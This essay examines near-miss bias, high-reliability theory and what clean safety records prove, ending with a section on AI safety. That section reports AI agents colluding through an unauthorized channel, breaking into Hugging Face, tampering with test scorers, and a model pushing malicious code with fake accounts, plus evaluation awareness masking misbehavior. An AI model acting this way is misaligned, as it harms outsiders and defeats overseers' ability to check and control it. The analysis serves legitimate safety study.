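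Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. On February 1, 2003, hot gas entered the hole as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven people on board died. The investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions for which they had pictures. The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

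Before Columbia's final flight, six shuttle flights had lost foam from the same part of the tank, and nobody noticed two of these losses until the investigation. In October 2002, a piece from that spot dented one of the boosters. Managers asked for an analysis but let shuttles keep flying before it was finished. Even if they had known about all six losses, the lack of a disaster would have been very weak grounds for treating a seventh as routine, because by the usual 5 percent standard it would have ruled out only a chance of catastrophe above about 39 percent per loss.

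The two accidents closely fit the research on near-miss bias, but they can't show how much the bias contributed. NASA was also under pressure to keep to its schedule, and engineers found it hard to get their concerns past managers. Tinsley writes in a 2023 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that dysfunctional leadership sometimes explains why organizations fail to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychological causes also contribute. Ignored warnings are also easy to find after a disaster, so a fair test would include organizations that had near misses but no later accident.

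### Which near misses taught airlines something

Airlines make such a test possible because there are many of them and they have far more incidents than accidents. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley used American data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether an airline had fewer accidents after gaining experience of different kinds of events. They compared each airline statistically with itself over time, so permanent differences between airlines could not produce the result.

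Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger. This is what one would expect if organizations, like individuals, take more care after vulnerable near misses than after resilient ones.

Another explanation is that airlines had less to learn from the less alarming incidents. Some of these incidents may really have been harmless, and an airline that ignored them may have been right to spend its money elsewhere. Ruling this out would require evidence that the neglected incidents had a substantial chance of ending in an accident. Accidents are also so rare that the study could easily have missed a small improvement. The study is still stronger evidence than the shuttle cases, because the researchers did not choose the airlines for having had a famous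 disaster.

### Getting people to notice

A few studies have tested whether organizations can counteract the bias. In one study of anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions, more near misses were reported when the organization emphasized safety more and when the project was more important. This doesn't prove that people were better at noticing near misses, since more may have occurred. Laboratory experiments can avoid this problem by having everyone judge the same event.

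In three such experiments, short messages made MBA students, NASA managers and NASA contractors examine near misses more critically. The messages reminded people that they were accountable, that the project mattered or that the organization wanted to avoid risk. This is encouraging because such messages take little effort to send and worked on people with relevant experience. But the researchers measured how people judged a near miss, not whether fewer accidents followed.

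A message that makes people more worried about near misses will also make them more worried about harmless ones. The experiments would be more convincing if participants judged both dangerous and harmless near misses, and the messages helped them tell the two apart. An organization that treats every minor fault as a near disaster will soon run out of time and money, and its staff may stop listening to warnings.

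Organizations could also counter outcome bias by having reviewers judge a decision before they learn how it turned out. In the space mission story, reviewers would read that the manager had skipped the review and ignored the possible flaw, but not whether the spacecraft survived. Telling people to disregard the outcome is unlikely to be enough, since Baron and Hershey's students already agreed that they should. But the outcome sometimes reveals information that reviewers would eventually need, such as whether the flaw existed.

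### When it is reasonable to feel safer

Someone who knows how often a failure occurs but not how good the barriers are should feel safer when a barrier holds. Baron and Hershey make the same point with a deck of cards. A person who knows nothing about the deck can learn the proportion of red cards by drawing some, but someone who knows it is an ordinary deck and puts each card back has no reason to change their estimate, however many red cards they draw.

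The rover experiment resembles the ordinary deck only if participants fully trusted the 40 percent figure. A participant might instead have thought the true chance of wheel failure was equally likely to be 40 percent or 10 percent, an average of 25 percent. The rover would have a 22 percent chance of surviving three storms at the higher risk and a 73 percent chance at the lower one. After learning that it had survived three, this participant should lower the estimate from 25 percent to about 17 percent. Some of the extra willingness to drive could then be sensible.

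Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people treat near misses as successes because they are rationally updating on the evidence. Their best evidence against this is that participants in the near-miss group felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability, which should also have fallen if they were updating. Rational updating is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but this finding doesn't quite rule it out. Participants who had just read "40 percent" may have repeated the figure when asked, while privately doubting that it applied to a rover with such a good record.

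People's opposite responses to resilient and vulnerable near misses are also less clearly irrational than they seem. A storm that wrecks a neighbor's car is evidence that such storms are destructive, and a storm that leaves the whole street untouched is evidence that they are not, so people may have good reason to respond to them differently. The case for bias is strongest when everyone has the same reliable figure for the risk, because a story about one storm should then barely change their estimates.

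A difference between two groups also doesn't show which group chose well. Whether driving was a mistake depends on what a day's progress was worth compared with the rover. People without near-miss information may sometimes be too cautious, and a near miss might bring them closer to the right decision.

The manager ratings are harder to defend. Raters knew what the manager had done and that the position of the sun had saved the mission, so uncertainty about a barrier's reliability could not justify rating the manager higher when the sun was in a favorable position. In practice, nobody tells people that an escape was due to luck. They have to work that out, and the experiments provide little evidence of how well they do it.

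### How well the findings hold up

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, following a publicly preregistered plan, and found outcome bias again. Each person saw only one ending, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The effect was much larger than in the original experiment. Average ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after success than after failure, depending on who had made the decision. At that size, a randomly chosen person who read about a success would give a higher rating than one who read about a failure roughly 71 to 78 percent of the time. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

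The evidence for near-miss bias itself is broader but less independent. Dillon, Tinsley and their collaborators have found the bias among students, NASA staff, the general public and risk experts, in judgments about spacecraft, storms and oil wells. However, this small group did most of the research, and the hurricane experiments used hypothetical scenarios, so participants risked nothing by saying they would stay home.

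Field studies have more mixed results. AIHA's article calls the research unequivocal in finding that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them, but Dillon describes a study that suggests a weaker effect. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter examined what people did when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. They found no sign that Bertha had made people ignore the new warning, and the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in residents' decisions. These people had taken precautions against Bertha, though, and someone who had ignored the Bertha warning and come to no harm might have drawn a different lesson.

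*Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that residents thought their risk was lower after a wildfire narrowly missed them, but intended to do more about it, for all nine precautions in the study. The simple account of near-miss bias would not predict this combination. The residents may have been right to lower their estimate, because a fire burns fuel that the next one would need. People also don't always carry out their stated intentions. Even so, people can feel safer after a near miss and still prepare better for the next one, so an organization's growing confidence doesn't prove that it has become careless.

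## What would show that safety is the organization's own doing?

The case for skill is strongest where people do something dangerous thousands of times a year and almost never fail. In 1987 Karl Weick, a psychologist in the Berkeley group of high-reliability researchers, called reliability a "dynamic non-event". Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues explain in *HRO and RE* (2019) that the result is a "non-event" because nobody notices an accident that didn't happen. The work behind it is "dynamic" because people keep making small adjustments that hold each problem in check for the moment. An outsider who sees only the result could easily think, wrongly, that the hazard is mild.

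Erik Hollnagel, a leading figure in the related field of resilience engineering, objected that nobody can count events that do not happen. He proposed counting the activities that go well, since even a job that fails once in 10,000 attempts offers 9,999 successes to learn from. But that total measures only how often people did the work, and it includes easy successes along with those that took skill. To separate them, one would have to count the problems that people corrected.

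### Landing aircraft on a ship

Rochlin and colleagues watched people make such corrections on American aircraft carriers. A landing plane catches a cable with a hook on its tail, and four arresting-gear engines below deck absorb the pull. The crew has to set each engine for the incoming plane. A setting meant for a heavier plane can tear the hook out, and one meant for a lighter plane can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship may follow the settings over the radio. The experienced ones hardly listen to the words, but react almost instantly to anything out of the routine.

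Separate teams set the four engines by hand in different compartments. Only a mistake in the control tower could make all four settings wrong at once, and the tower has its own checks. This arrangement partly addresses Butler and Finelli's warning about barriers that share a cause of failure.

Nearly all of an aircraft carrier's crew changes about every forty months, so a few gifted people can hardly explain its safety record, though they might explain the record of a warning center where Stanislav Petrov was on duty. Rochlin and colleagues thought the turnover even helped, because constant retraining and newcomers' ideas kept people from becoming complacent. Much of the knowledge the crew needs isn't in any manual, and long-serving petty officers bring it with them as they move from ship to ship.

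Air traffic controllers work in almost the opposite way. They train for a long time, stay in stable teams and follow fixed, deliberately cautious rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. Safety that comes from such rules still counts as skill, because the organization chose and enforces them.

### Many chances to fail

By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 of these landings, with about a million engine settings. No wrong setting was recorded as causing the loss of an aircraft. By the rule of three, this rules out a loss rate above about 1 in 83,000 landings. But the ship averaged 10,000 landings a year over about 25 years of service, so its record is still consistent with one such loss about every eight years.

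A large number of operations therefore doesn't automatically give a low limit on accidents per year. It is useful because it gives a badly run organization many chances to fail. We can measure this by estimating how many catastrophes such an organization would be expected to have had with the same exposure. The risks in the second column below are assumptions chosen only for illustration.

| Clean record | Assumed risk in a poor organization | Catastrophes it should have had | Chance that it would have had none |
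|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, 250,000 landings | 1 aircraft lost to a wrong setting per 10,000 landings | 25 | 1 in 70 billion |
| British air traffic control, 11 million flights | 1 collision per million flights | 11 | 1 in 60,000 |
| American reactors since Three Mile Island, 4,500 reactor-years | 1 meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years | 4.5 | 1% |
| Nuclear forces, 77 years | 1 accidental war per 100 years | 0.77 | 46% |

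On these assumptions, luck is not a serious explanation for the first two records, but it is a very good one for the last. The table doesn't rule out a mild hazard, though. If even a poor crew would lose only one aircraft in 100,000 landings, we would expect it to have had 2.5 losses, and its chance of a clean record rises to 8 percent. If it would lose only one in 10 million, a clean record is almost certain and is no evidence of the crew's skill.

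The case for skill therefore needs separate evidence that unskilled crews are dangerous. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier for which the Navy had cut pre-deployment training by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The researchers could see this without an accident, but they already believed in the value of training and might have been quick to notice trouble.

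Naval aircraft losses also suggest that the hazard is not mild. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy had 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Even if it made only a quarter as many flights in 2015, its losses per flight would have fallen by 96 percent. Better equipment, including angled decks and new landing systems, explains part of this drop. The Navy had to relearn its procedures for each change, mostly at sea and without a manual, but the totals don't show how much of the improvement came from this relearning.

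The Enterprise's perfect record is also slightly less impressive than it seems. Experienced petty officers and flight-deck officers estimated that there had been six or seven serious setting errors across the whole fleet in 20 years, which Rochlin and colleagues converted to a rate of about one in a million settings. At that rate, a ship has a 37 percent chance of making no serious errors in a million settings, so the Enterprise may have been no better than the rest of a very good fleet. It also ran aground on a rock off San Diego, possibly in part because of an unusually difficult exercise, so skill at avoiding one kind of accident does not guarantee skill at avoiding another.

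The most useful number would be how many errors in setting the engines were caught in time, but the Navy had no record of these errors because it did not require crews to report them. A thousand caught errors would have been strong evidence that the checks prevented accidents, while only two might mean that the engines are simply easy to set.

### Can either theory be wrong?

Sagan's book treated high-reliability theory and normal accident theory as rivals. In 1994, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin answered Perrow, and La Porte also replied to Sagan. According to Haavik and colleagues, La Porte and Rochlin consider the two theories compatible. They accept that normal accidents exist and that Perrow described the conditions for them correctly, but they think those conditions should produce more accidents than we see. High-reliability researchers try to explain why there are fewer. Schulman (2021),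 who also works in this tradition, likewise accepts that error remains possible in the organizations he studies.

This position is reasonable, but "more accidents than we see" means little without a number, and Perrow's theory does not include one. His forecast for American reactors did, but it covered near accidents too, so how accurate it was depends heavily on which events one counts.

Critics can also object that nothing would ever refute high-reliability theory. If an organization has a clean record, its practices get the credit. If it has an accident, the theory's defenders can say that it was not really a high-reliability organization. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide which organizations qualify before they know the results. Weick and his colleagues listed five marks of such organizations:

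- They are preoccupied with failure.
- They are reluctant to accept simple explanations.
- They pay close attention to the work as it happens.
- They prepare to recover from trouble.
- They defer to whoever has the most expertise.

The raters should not know the accident record. Someone who knows that a plant has just exploded will find it hard to believe that its managers were preoccupied with failure.

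Normal accident theory has the same problem. In *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, Silvast and Kelman (2013) point out that even a long accident-free record doesn't rule out a future accident, so a follower of Perrow can always say that the accident hasn't happened yet. They also note that whether a normal accident occurred depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. They conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable, but still think engineers should learn it, because society keeps building technologies as if the theory were untrue.

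A follower of Perrow could make his theory testable by predicting an accident rate. At a rate of one core-melt accident per 1,000 reactor-years, the world should have had about 20 by the end of 2024. It had three, and the chance of three or fewer at that rate would have been about 3 in a million. But three accidents would easily fit a predicted rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years, and would also fit La Porte and Rochlin's claim that good organizations make accidents rare.

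Perrow's theory also implies that some industries should have more accidents than others, which is easier to check. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, and mining among the loosely coupled ones. Leveson and colleagues reply that mining has always been very dangerous, while airliners have remarkably few accidents. They may be right that he misclassified many systems, but if anyone can reclassify a system after seeing its accident rate, the theory again becomes impossible to refute. Perrow himself suggested a better test, applying stricter definitions to systems he had not studied.

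The two schools also disagree about whether one organization can use both central and local control, which researchers can observe directly. Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time to improvise, while complex systems need local control because only people on the spot can understand what is happening. He concluded that a system that is both would need two incompatible kinds of organization. The Berkeley researchers answered that organizations can switch between them. On aircraft carriers, they saw a steep military hierarchy behave as if it were almost flat during flight operations.

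That refutes the claim that no organization can combine the two, at least for emergencies that crews have rehearsed. It does not show that switching would work in the unforeseen emergencies Perrow had in mind. The debate has made little progress on such points. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that its main arguments have been remarkably stable over the years.

### Evidence that does not wait for an accident

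People in the organizations that the optimists admire put little trust in their own clean records. *High-Reliability Health Care* describes them as never satisfied with months or years without an accident, and valuing reports of errors and close calls. Outsiders can also look for evidence that is available whether or not a catastrophe has happened.

Barriers are the easiest part to test. Suppose referees on a carrier deliberately called out the wrong aircraft weight, with no plane in the air, and counted how often somebody objected. If somebody objected in all 300 trials, it would be hard to believe that the check fails more than about 1 percent of the time. The trials should be unannounced, because a crew that knows about a test will be unusually alert, and some should take place at the end of a long night.

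Without such tests, a barrier can stay broken for years without anyone noticing. The psychologist James Reason warned that elaborate layers of defense make a system opaque to the people who control it. Debris could have blocked the sump at Davis-Besse ever since the plant was built, but nobody had needed the sump. Tests can also create dangers of their own, as when a training tape set off a false alarm at NORAD, and they can't cover combinations of failures that nobody has imagined.

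Comparing organizations that face the same hazard is the best way to separate skill from a mild hazard. Haavik and colleagues describe a pediatric intensive care unit that gave bedside nurses more authority to make decisions and trained them for it. Deaths fell during the change, and very few nurses left. The unit's leaders had to work hard to protect the arrangement from the rest of the hospital, and the unit eventually went back to its old ways.

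This comparison is of the same unit before and during the change, so a difference in the basic hazard is less likely to explain the fall in deaths than if we were comparing two hospitals. The patients or treatments may still have changed, and one unit is a small sample. Data from several units that changed at different times would be much better evidence. Accidental nuclear war is too rare to compare outcomes this way, but one can still compare precautions, such as storing warheads apart from their missiles.

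Predictions are valuable because nobody can adjust them to fit the result. In 1987, when the Soviet Union was fitting out its first large carrier, Rochlin and colleagues predicted that its crew would need several training cycles of perhaps two or three years each to approach Western rates of flying. They also expected some deaths unless the Soviet navy was "remarkably lucky". If a navy without carrier experience had quickly matched the American one, that would have been evidence against their claim that the American record depended on accumulated skill.

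The ship became the Admiral Kuznetsov, and in 2016 it lost two fighters within a month off Syria after trouble with its arresting cables. This fits the prediction only loosely, since the losses came some 25 years after the ship entered service, and the navy had been short of money for much of that time. The exception for luck also weakened the forecast of deaths, because a clean record would not have disproved it. A more precise forecast would have specified a number of accidents per 10,000 landings.

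Outside auditors are useful because insiders may be reluctant to admit that their organization is unprepared. Rochlin and colleagues saw this in the Navy, where "can-do" officers hesitated to say they were not ready until the situation was very bad. But outsiders can be lenient too. When the carrier with the shortened training went through its exercise, the referees adjusted their evaluation to compensate.

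An audit is informative only if badly run organizations usually fail it. If 95 percent of good plants and 80 percent of bad ones pass, a good plant is only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so passing is weak evidence that a plant is good. If only 20 percent of bad plants pass, a good plant is almost 5 times as likely to pass. The federal inspectors who praised a Union Carbide plant shortly before its gas release were probably giving an audit that most bad plants would pass. Auditors could measure their reliability by recording their ratings and later checking which plants had serious precursors to accidents.

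### When reports of near misses rise

The number of reported near misses is the number that happen multiplied by the share that people report. If reports double, near misses may have doubled, or staff may have become twice as likely to report them. A manager who treats every rise as bad news will discourage staff from reporting, which makes the reports less useful.

Comparing serious incidents with minor ones can help show whether reports are rising because staff are more candid or because more incidents are happening. Serious incidents are hard to hide, so staff usually report most of them already, and greater candor mainly adds reports of minor ones.

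| | Serious incidents | Serious ones reported | Minor incidents | Minor ones reported | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 9 | 200 | 20 | 29 |
| Second year, if danger doubled | 20 | 18 | 400 | 40 | 58 |
| Second year, if candor grew | 10 | 10 | 200 | 48 | 58 |

The total number of reports doubles in both cases, but serious reports double only if the danger did. Even a rise from 9 to 18 serious reports could be chance. If the danger had not changed, 18 or more of the 27 serious reports would still fall in the second year about 6 percent of the time.

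A second source of incident data that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report gives a better check. Suppose automatic monitoring detects 50 incidents in a year and staff report 20, including 10 of the 50 that the monitor found, or one in five. If staff were equally likely to report the incidents the monitor missed, their 20 reports imply about 100 incidents in all. If they are more likely to report incidents that they know the monitor has seen, the true total is higher. The organization can repeat the calculation the next year to see whether the total or the reporting rate has changed.

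The definition of a near miss must also stay the same. For *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, Kutsch, Siala and colleagues (2025) interviewed members of a large defense organization and found that classifying errors as near misses or accidents involved balancing anticipation of errors against responses after the fact. If people narrow their definition of an accident, they can record more near misses even though nothing else has changed. The American reactor precursor scores largely avoid this problem, because plants must report certain events and analysts apply numerical thresholds.

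### When the best results are a bad sign

Looking for skill among the organizations with the most impressive results can be a mistake, as Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012). In their model, players differ in skill and in how strongly one success makes the next more likely. The players with the most extreme runs of success tend to be those whose early luck led to more success. The players just below them are more skilled on average.

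Risk-taking can have a similar effect. Suppose 900 careful companies and 100 reckless ones drill oil wells. Only 1 percent of the careful companies finish in record time without an accident, because they stop to check things, while 20 percent of the reckless ones do. The record-setters without an accident will then be 9 careful companies and 20 reckless ones, so anyone who copies one of them will usually be copying a reckless company that was lucky.

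A clean record always counts somewhat in a company's favor, because recklessness makes accidents more likely. The warning sign in this example is success at something a company can achieve by taking risks, such as speed or low cost. An accident-free organization that is also much faster and cheaper than its competitors needs closer inspection than one that is average at both.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found that when selection is repeated, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall. This can happen if luck carries over from one round to the next and is occasionally enormous, because eventually only the luckiest are left. It should not happen to organizations that each run a fixed, independent risk of catastrophe every year, because the safer ones then make up a growing share of the survivors.

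Near-miss reports can mislead in the same way as record drilling times. A plant that reports no near misses may have had none, but if most similar plants report dozens, it is more likely that reports are being suppressed. A regulator who gives a prize for the lowest count may well give it to the plant whose staff are most afraid to report.

### Do safety-culture scores predict accidents?

Many organizations survey employees about whether managers take safety seriously and whether people feel free to raise concerns. If the scores predicted accidents, they would provide evidence about skill long before a catastrophe. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), by Jeremy Beus, Stephanie Payne and colleagues, pooled earlier studies. Companies with better scores tended to have fewer injuries afterward, but past injuries predicted the scores better than the scores predicted later injuries. The scores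 also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods.

Employees apparently judge safety partly by their organization's accident record. After a long run without an accident, they may rate safety highly because of the clean record, and managers may then cite those ratings as independent proof that the record was due to skill. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers would have to compare organizations with similar past records and see whether the ratings still predict later accidents.

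Few have done so in health care, where high-reliability ideas have been especially popular. Haavik and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Tolk and others, which found that researchers had concentrated on designing better questionnaires and paid less attention to whether changing a hospital's culture made it more reliable.

Preventing injuries at work is also different from preventing catastrophes, since a factory can prevent falls and cuts while neglecting a valve that could destroy the building. Testing the scores against catastrophes would take an enormous study. Suppose 100 plants with good scores each have an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, and 100 with poor scores each have twice that risk. Over ten years, we would expect one catastrophe in the first group and two in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Serious precursors are common enough to test the scores against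 instead, provided the people who count them do not know the plants' scores.

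## What does the absence of an AI catastrophe say about AI safety practice?

Artificial intelligence has contributed to many small harms, but it has not yet caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. AI companies train their models to behave well, test them before release and monitor how people use them. It is tempting to conclude from the clean record that these practices work, but the argument needs several premises:

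1. People have used AI long enough that poor practice would probably have led to a catastrophe by now.
2. Future systems will be similar enough to past ones for the record to apply to them.
3. Good practice prevented a catastrophe, and the systems were not just too weak to cause one.
4. Models behave the same way in real use as they do in tests (for developers who cite good test results along with the record).

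Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a cautious version of the argument in its *Risk Report* (2026). It argues that experience with its earlier models suggests that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic also bases its case on how it trained and tested the models, not on the record alone.

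### A short record of changing systems

The public has used chatbots on a large scale only since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the usual 5 percent significance level, four years without a catastrophe rule out only annual risks above about 53 percent. The chance of four such years is 96 percent if the annual risk is 1 percent and 66 percent if it is 10 percent, so the record is only weak evidence for the lower figure. The record is even shorter for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own and could do more damage than a chatbot.

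Developers also replace their models every few months. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a repaired program is strictly speaking a new program, so a newly trained model is certainly a new system. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limit of its assessment, that a model's capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

Recent tests show that a new model can behave better or worse than the last. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs simulations in which an agent can insert malicious code into software that other people rely on. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. But when AISI tested several Claude models in October, the newer ones did it less often than Claude Mythos 5. Anyone who relied on the previous model's record would have been too optimistic about GPT-6 Astra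 and too pessimistic about the newer Claude models.

### Weak models or good practice?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

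If they are right, the record is clean mostly because the hazard has been mild. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a misaligned model attempts something catastrophic, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the attempt succeeds. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 100,000 a year. If a more capable model would succeed 1 time in 10, the risk rises to 1 in 100 a year, even if the company's safety practice is just as good. Four years without a catastrophe would be very likely at either level of risk.

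A chemical plant's hazard can grow when more people move nearby, but AI companies increase theirs on purpose, because the capabilities that make a model useful also make its failures more dangerous. The early signs are hard to read. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could speed up its own development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The company's best task-based tests for this danger no longer distinguish between its strongest models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

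Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Their review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it or redact anything. Such a right still makes published reviews weaker evidence, because outsiders might never see an unfavorable one.

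A safeguard can also fail without anything bad happening. According to the same blog, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, here about chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier. Someone judging by the absence of a catastrophe would have counted those eleven months as evidence that the classifiers worked. The flaw in the sump at Davis-Besse went unnoticed in the same way.

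### Two near misses in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, reported that about 1,200 agents were supposed to be working separately but used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack.

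At least two barriers failed. The agents could communicate when they should have been isolated, and their training did not stop them from attacking an outside company. The reason the damage was limited is less clear, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the security breach from the investigation. OpenAI deactivated the main model afterward, but it says the compromise of its own systems continued past July 13, the last day the investigation covered. The damage was probably limited in part because the agents were trying to do well on a test and had no evident reason to destroy anything, but OpenAI can't take credit for that.

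According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators found that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in order to trick it or tamper with it. This is more worrying than stealing answers, because an agent that tampers with a scorer interferes with how people check its work. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November that OpenAI had nevertheless called the event a "warning shot", which treats it as a disaster that almost happened. People tend to take more care after a near miss they see that way.

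The other near miss happened at AISI itself. From 25 to 28 July, it gave models a hacking exercise with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. Willison (2026), quoting AISI's technical paper, reports 19 cases in total of unauthorized action on the live internet across 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

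Cyber Daily reports that the exercises had been set up incorrectly and had no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more extreme methods. AISI had also not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The testers were therefore relying on alignment training, which was a weaker safeguard than they thought.

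The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) adds that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and investigated. That team deserves credit, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The maintainer worked for neither AISI nor Anthropic and had not agreed to take part in a test. If many other maintainers would have accepted the code, both organizations were lucky that the model chose this one.

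Anthropic's description of the incident became more severe. It first emphasized testing, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In October, after studying the transcripts, it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both descriptions can be true, since the test was badly set up and the model behaved badly in it.

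As far as anyone knows, neither incident came close to killing large numbers of people. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident and the AISI incident a near miss if the outcome being counted is a successful attack on an outside company, but both were only early precursors to a global catastrophe, with a small but unknown probability of escalating. They are stronger evidence about how often failures occur than about how likely failures are to escalate. Agents broke out of their limits in two organizations within a month, so it would be hard to argue that current training reliably prevents such behavior.

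The incidents also make it risky to rank companies by their worst accident so far. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He has since decided to work for METR and is critical of the whole industry, so he is not neutral, but he knew Anthropic's safety work from the inside.

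### When a model recognizes a test

Good test results could in principle make up for a short record, but only if models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. In a March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR warned that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, might weaken the company's alignment results.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, the testers will see misbehavior in 1 percent of their runs. If the next version recognizes 99 percent, they will see it in 0.1 percent. That would look like a tenfold improvement, but both versions would misbehave 10 percent of the time in real use.

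The October results for Claude have this problem. The newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Researchers could compare only the runs where the model showed no sign of suspicion, but a model might suspect a test without mentioning it.

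Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks everything is a game may attack a target it would leave alone in reality, much as people shoot at each other in video games. AISI said in August that it did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that AISI saw no clear sign that the same thing would happen outside tests.

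AISI later checked this explanation by replaying the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing a game, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may have treated the statement as part of a test.

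*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with published alignment scores. It is hard to tell from these scores whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, concludes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even for the next few months.

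### What a billion uses can reveal

AI's safety record is stronger evidence about some kinds of fault when exposure is measured in uses rather than years. People have used AI models billions of times, which is far more exposure than nuclear weapons or reactors have had. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, it will do so about 1,000 times in a billion uses, and the chance that it never does so is practically zero.

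The reply fails for a fault that appears only under conditions that users have rarely or never created. The following table compares four faults.

| Fault | Expected failures in a billion uses | Chance of no failure in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million uses, under any conditions | 1,000 | practically 0% |
| 1 in a billion uses, under any conditions | 1 | 37% |
| Half the time, under conditions that arise once in 10 billion uses | 0.05 | 95% |
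| Half the time, under conditions that have not yet arisen | 0 | 100% |

The last fault is by far the most common once its conditions arise, but a billion uses provide no evidence about it. Those conditions might include control over a company's computer network with nobody watching, or a real opportunity to escape human control. If developers later give models that kind of access in one use out of 1,000, the next billion uses will contain about 500,000 failures.

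The AISI incident is a real example of this. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in about one run out of five, so 43 runs were enough to find the problem. But the model had open internet access, no safety filters and a task with no apparent solution, a combination that is rare in ordinary use. Billions of ordinary conversations could therefore have gone well without revealing the problem.

Heavy public use also doesn't test models that the public cannot use. In the Hugging Face attack, only about 5 percent of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from an internal OpenAI model. A developer may give its newest model broad access to company computers before the public has used it.

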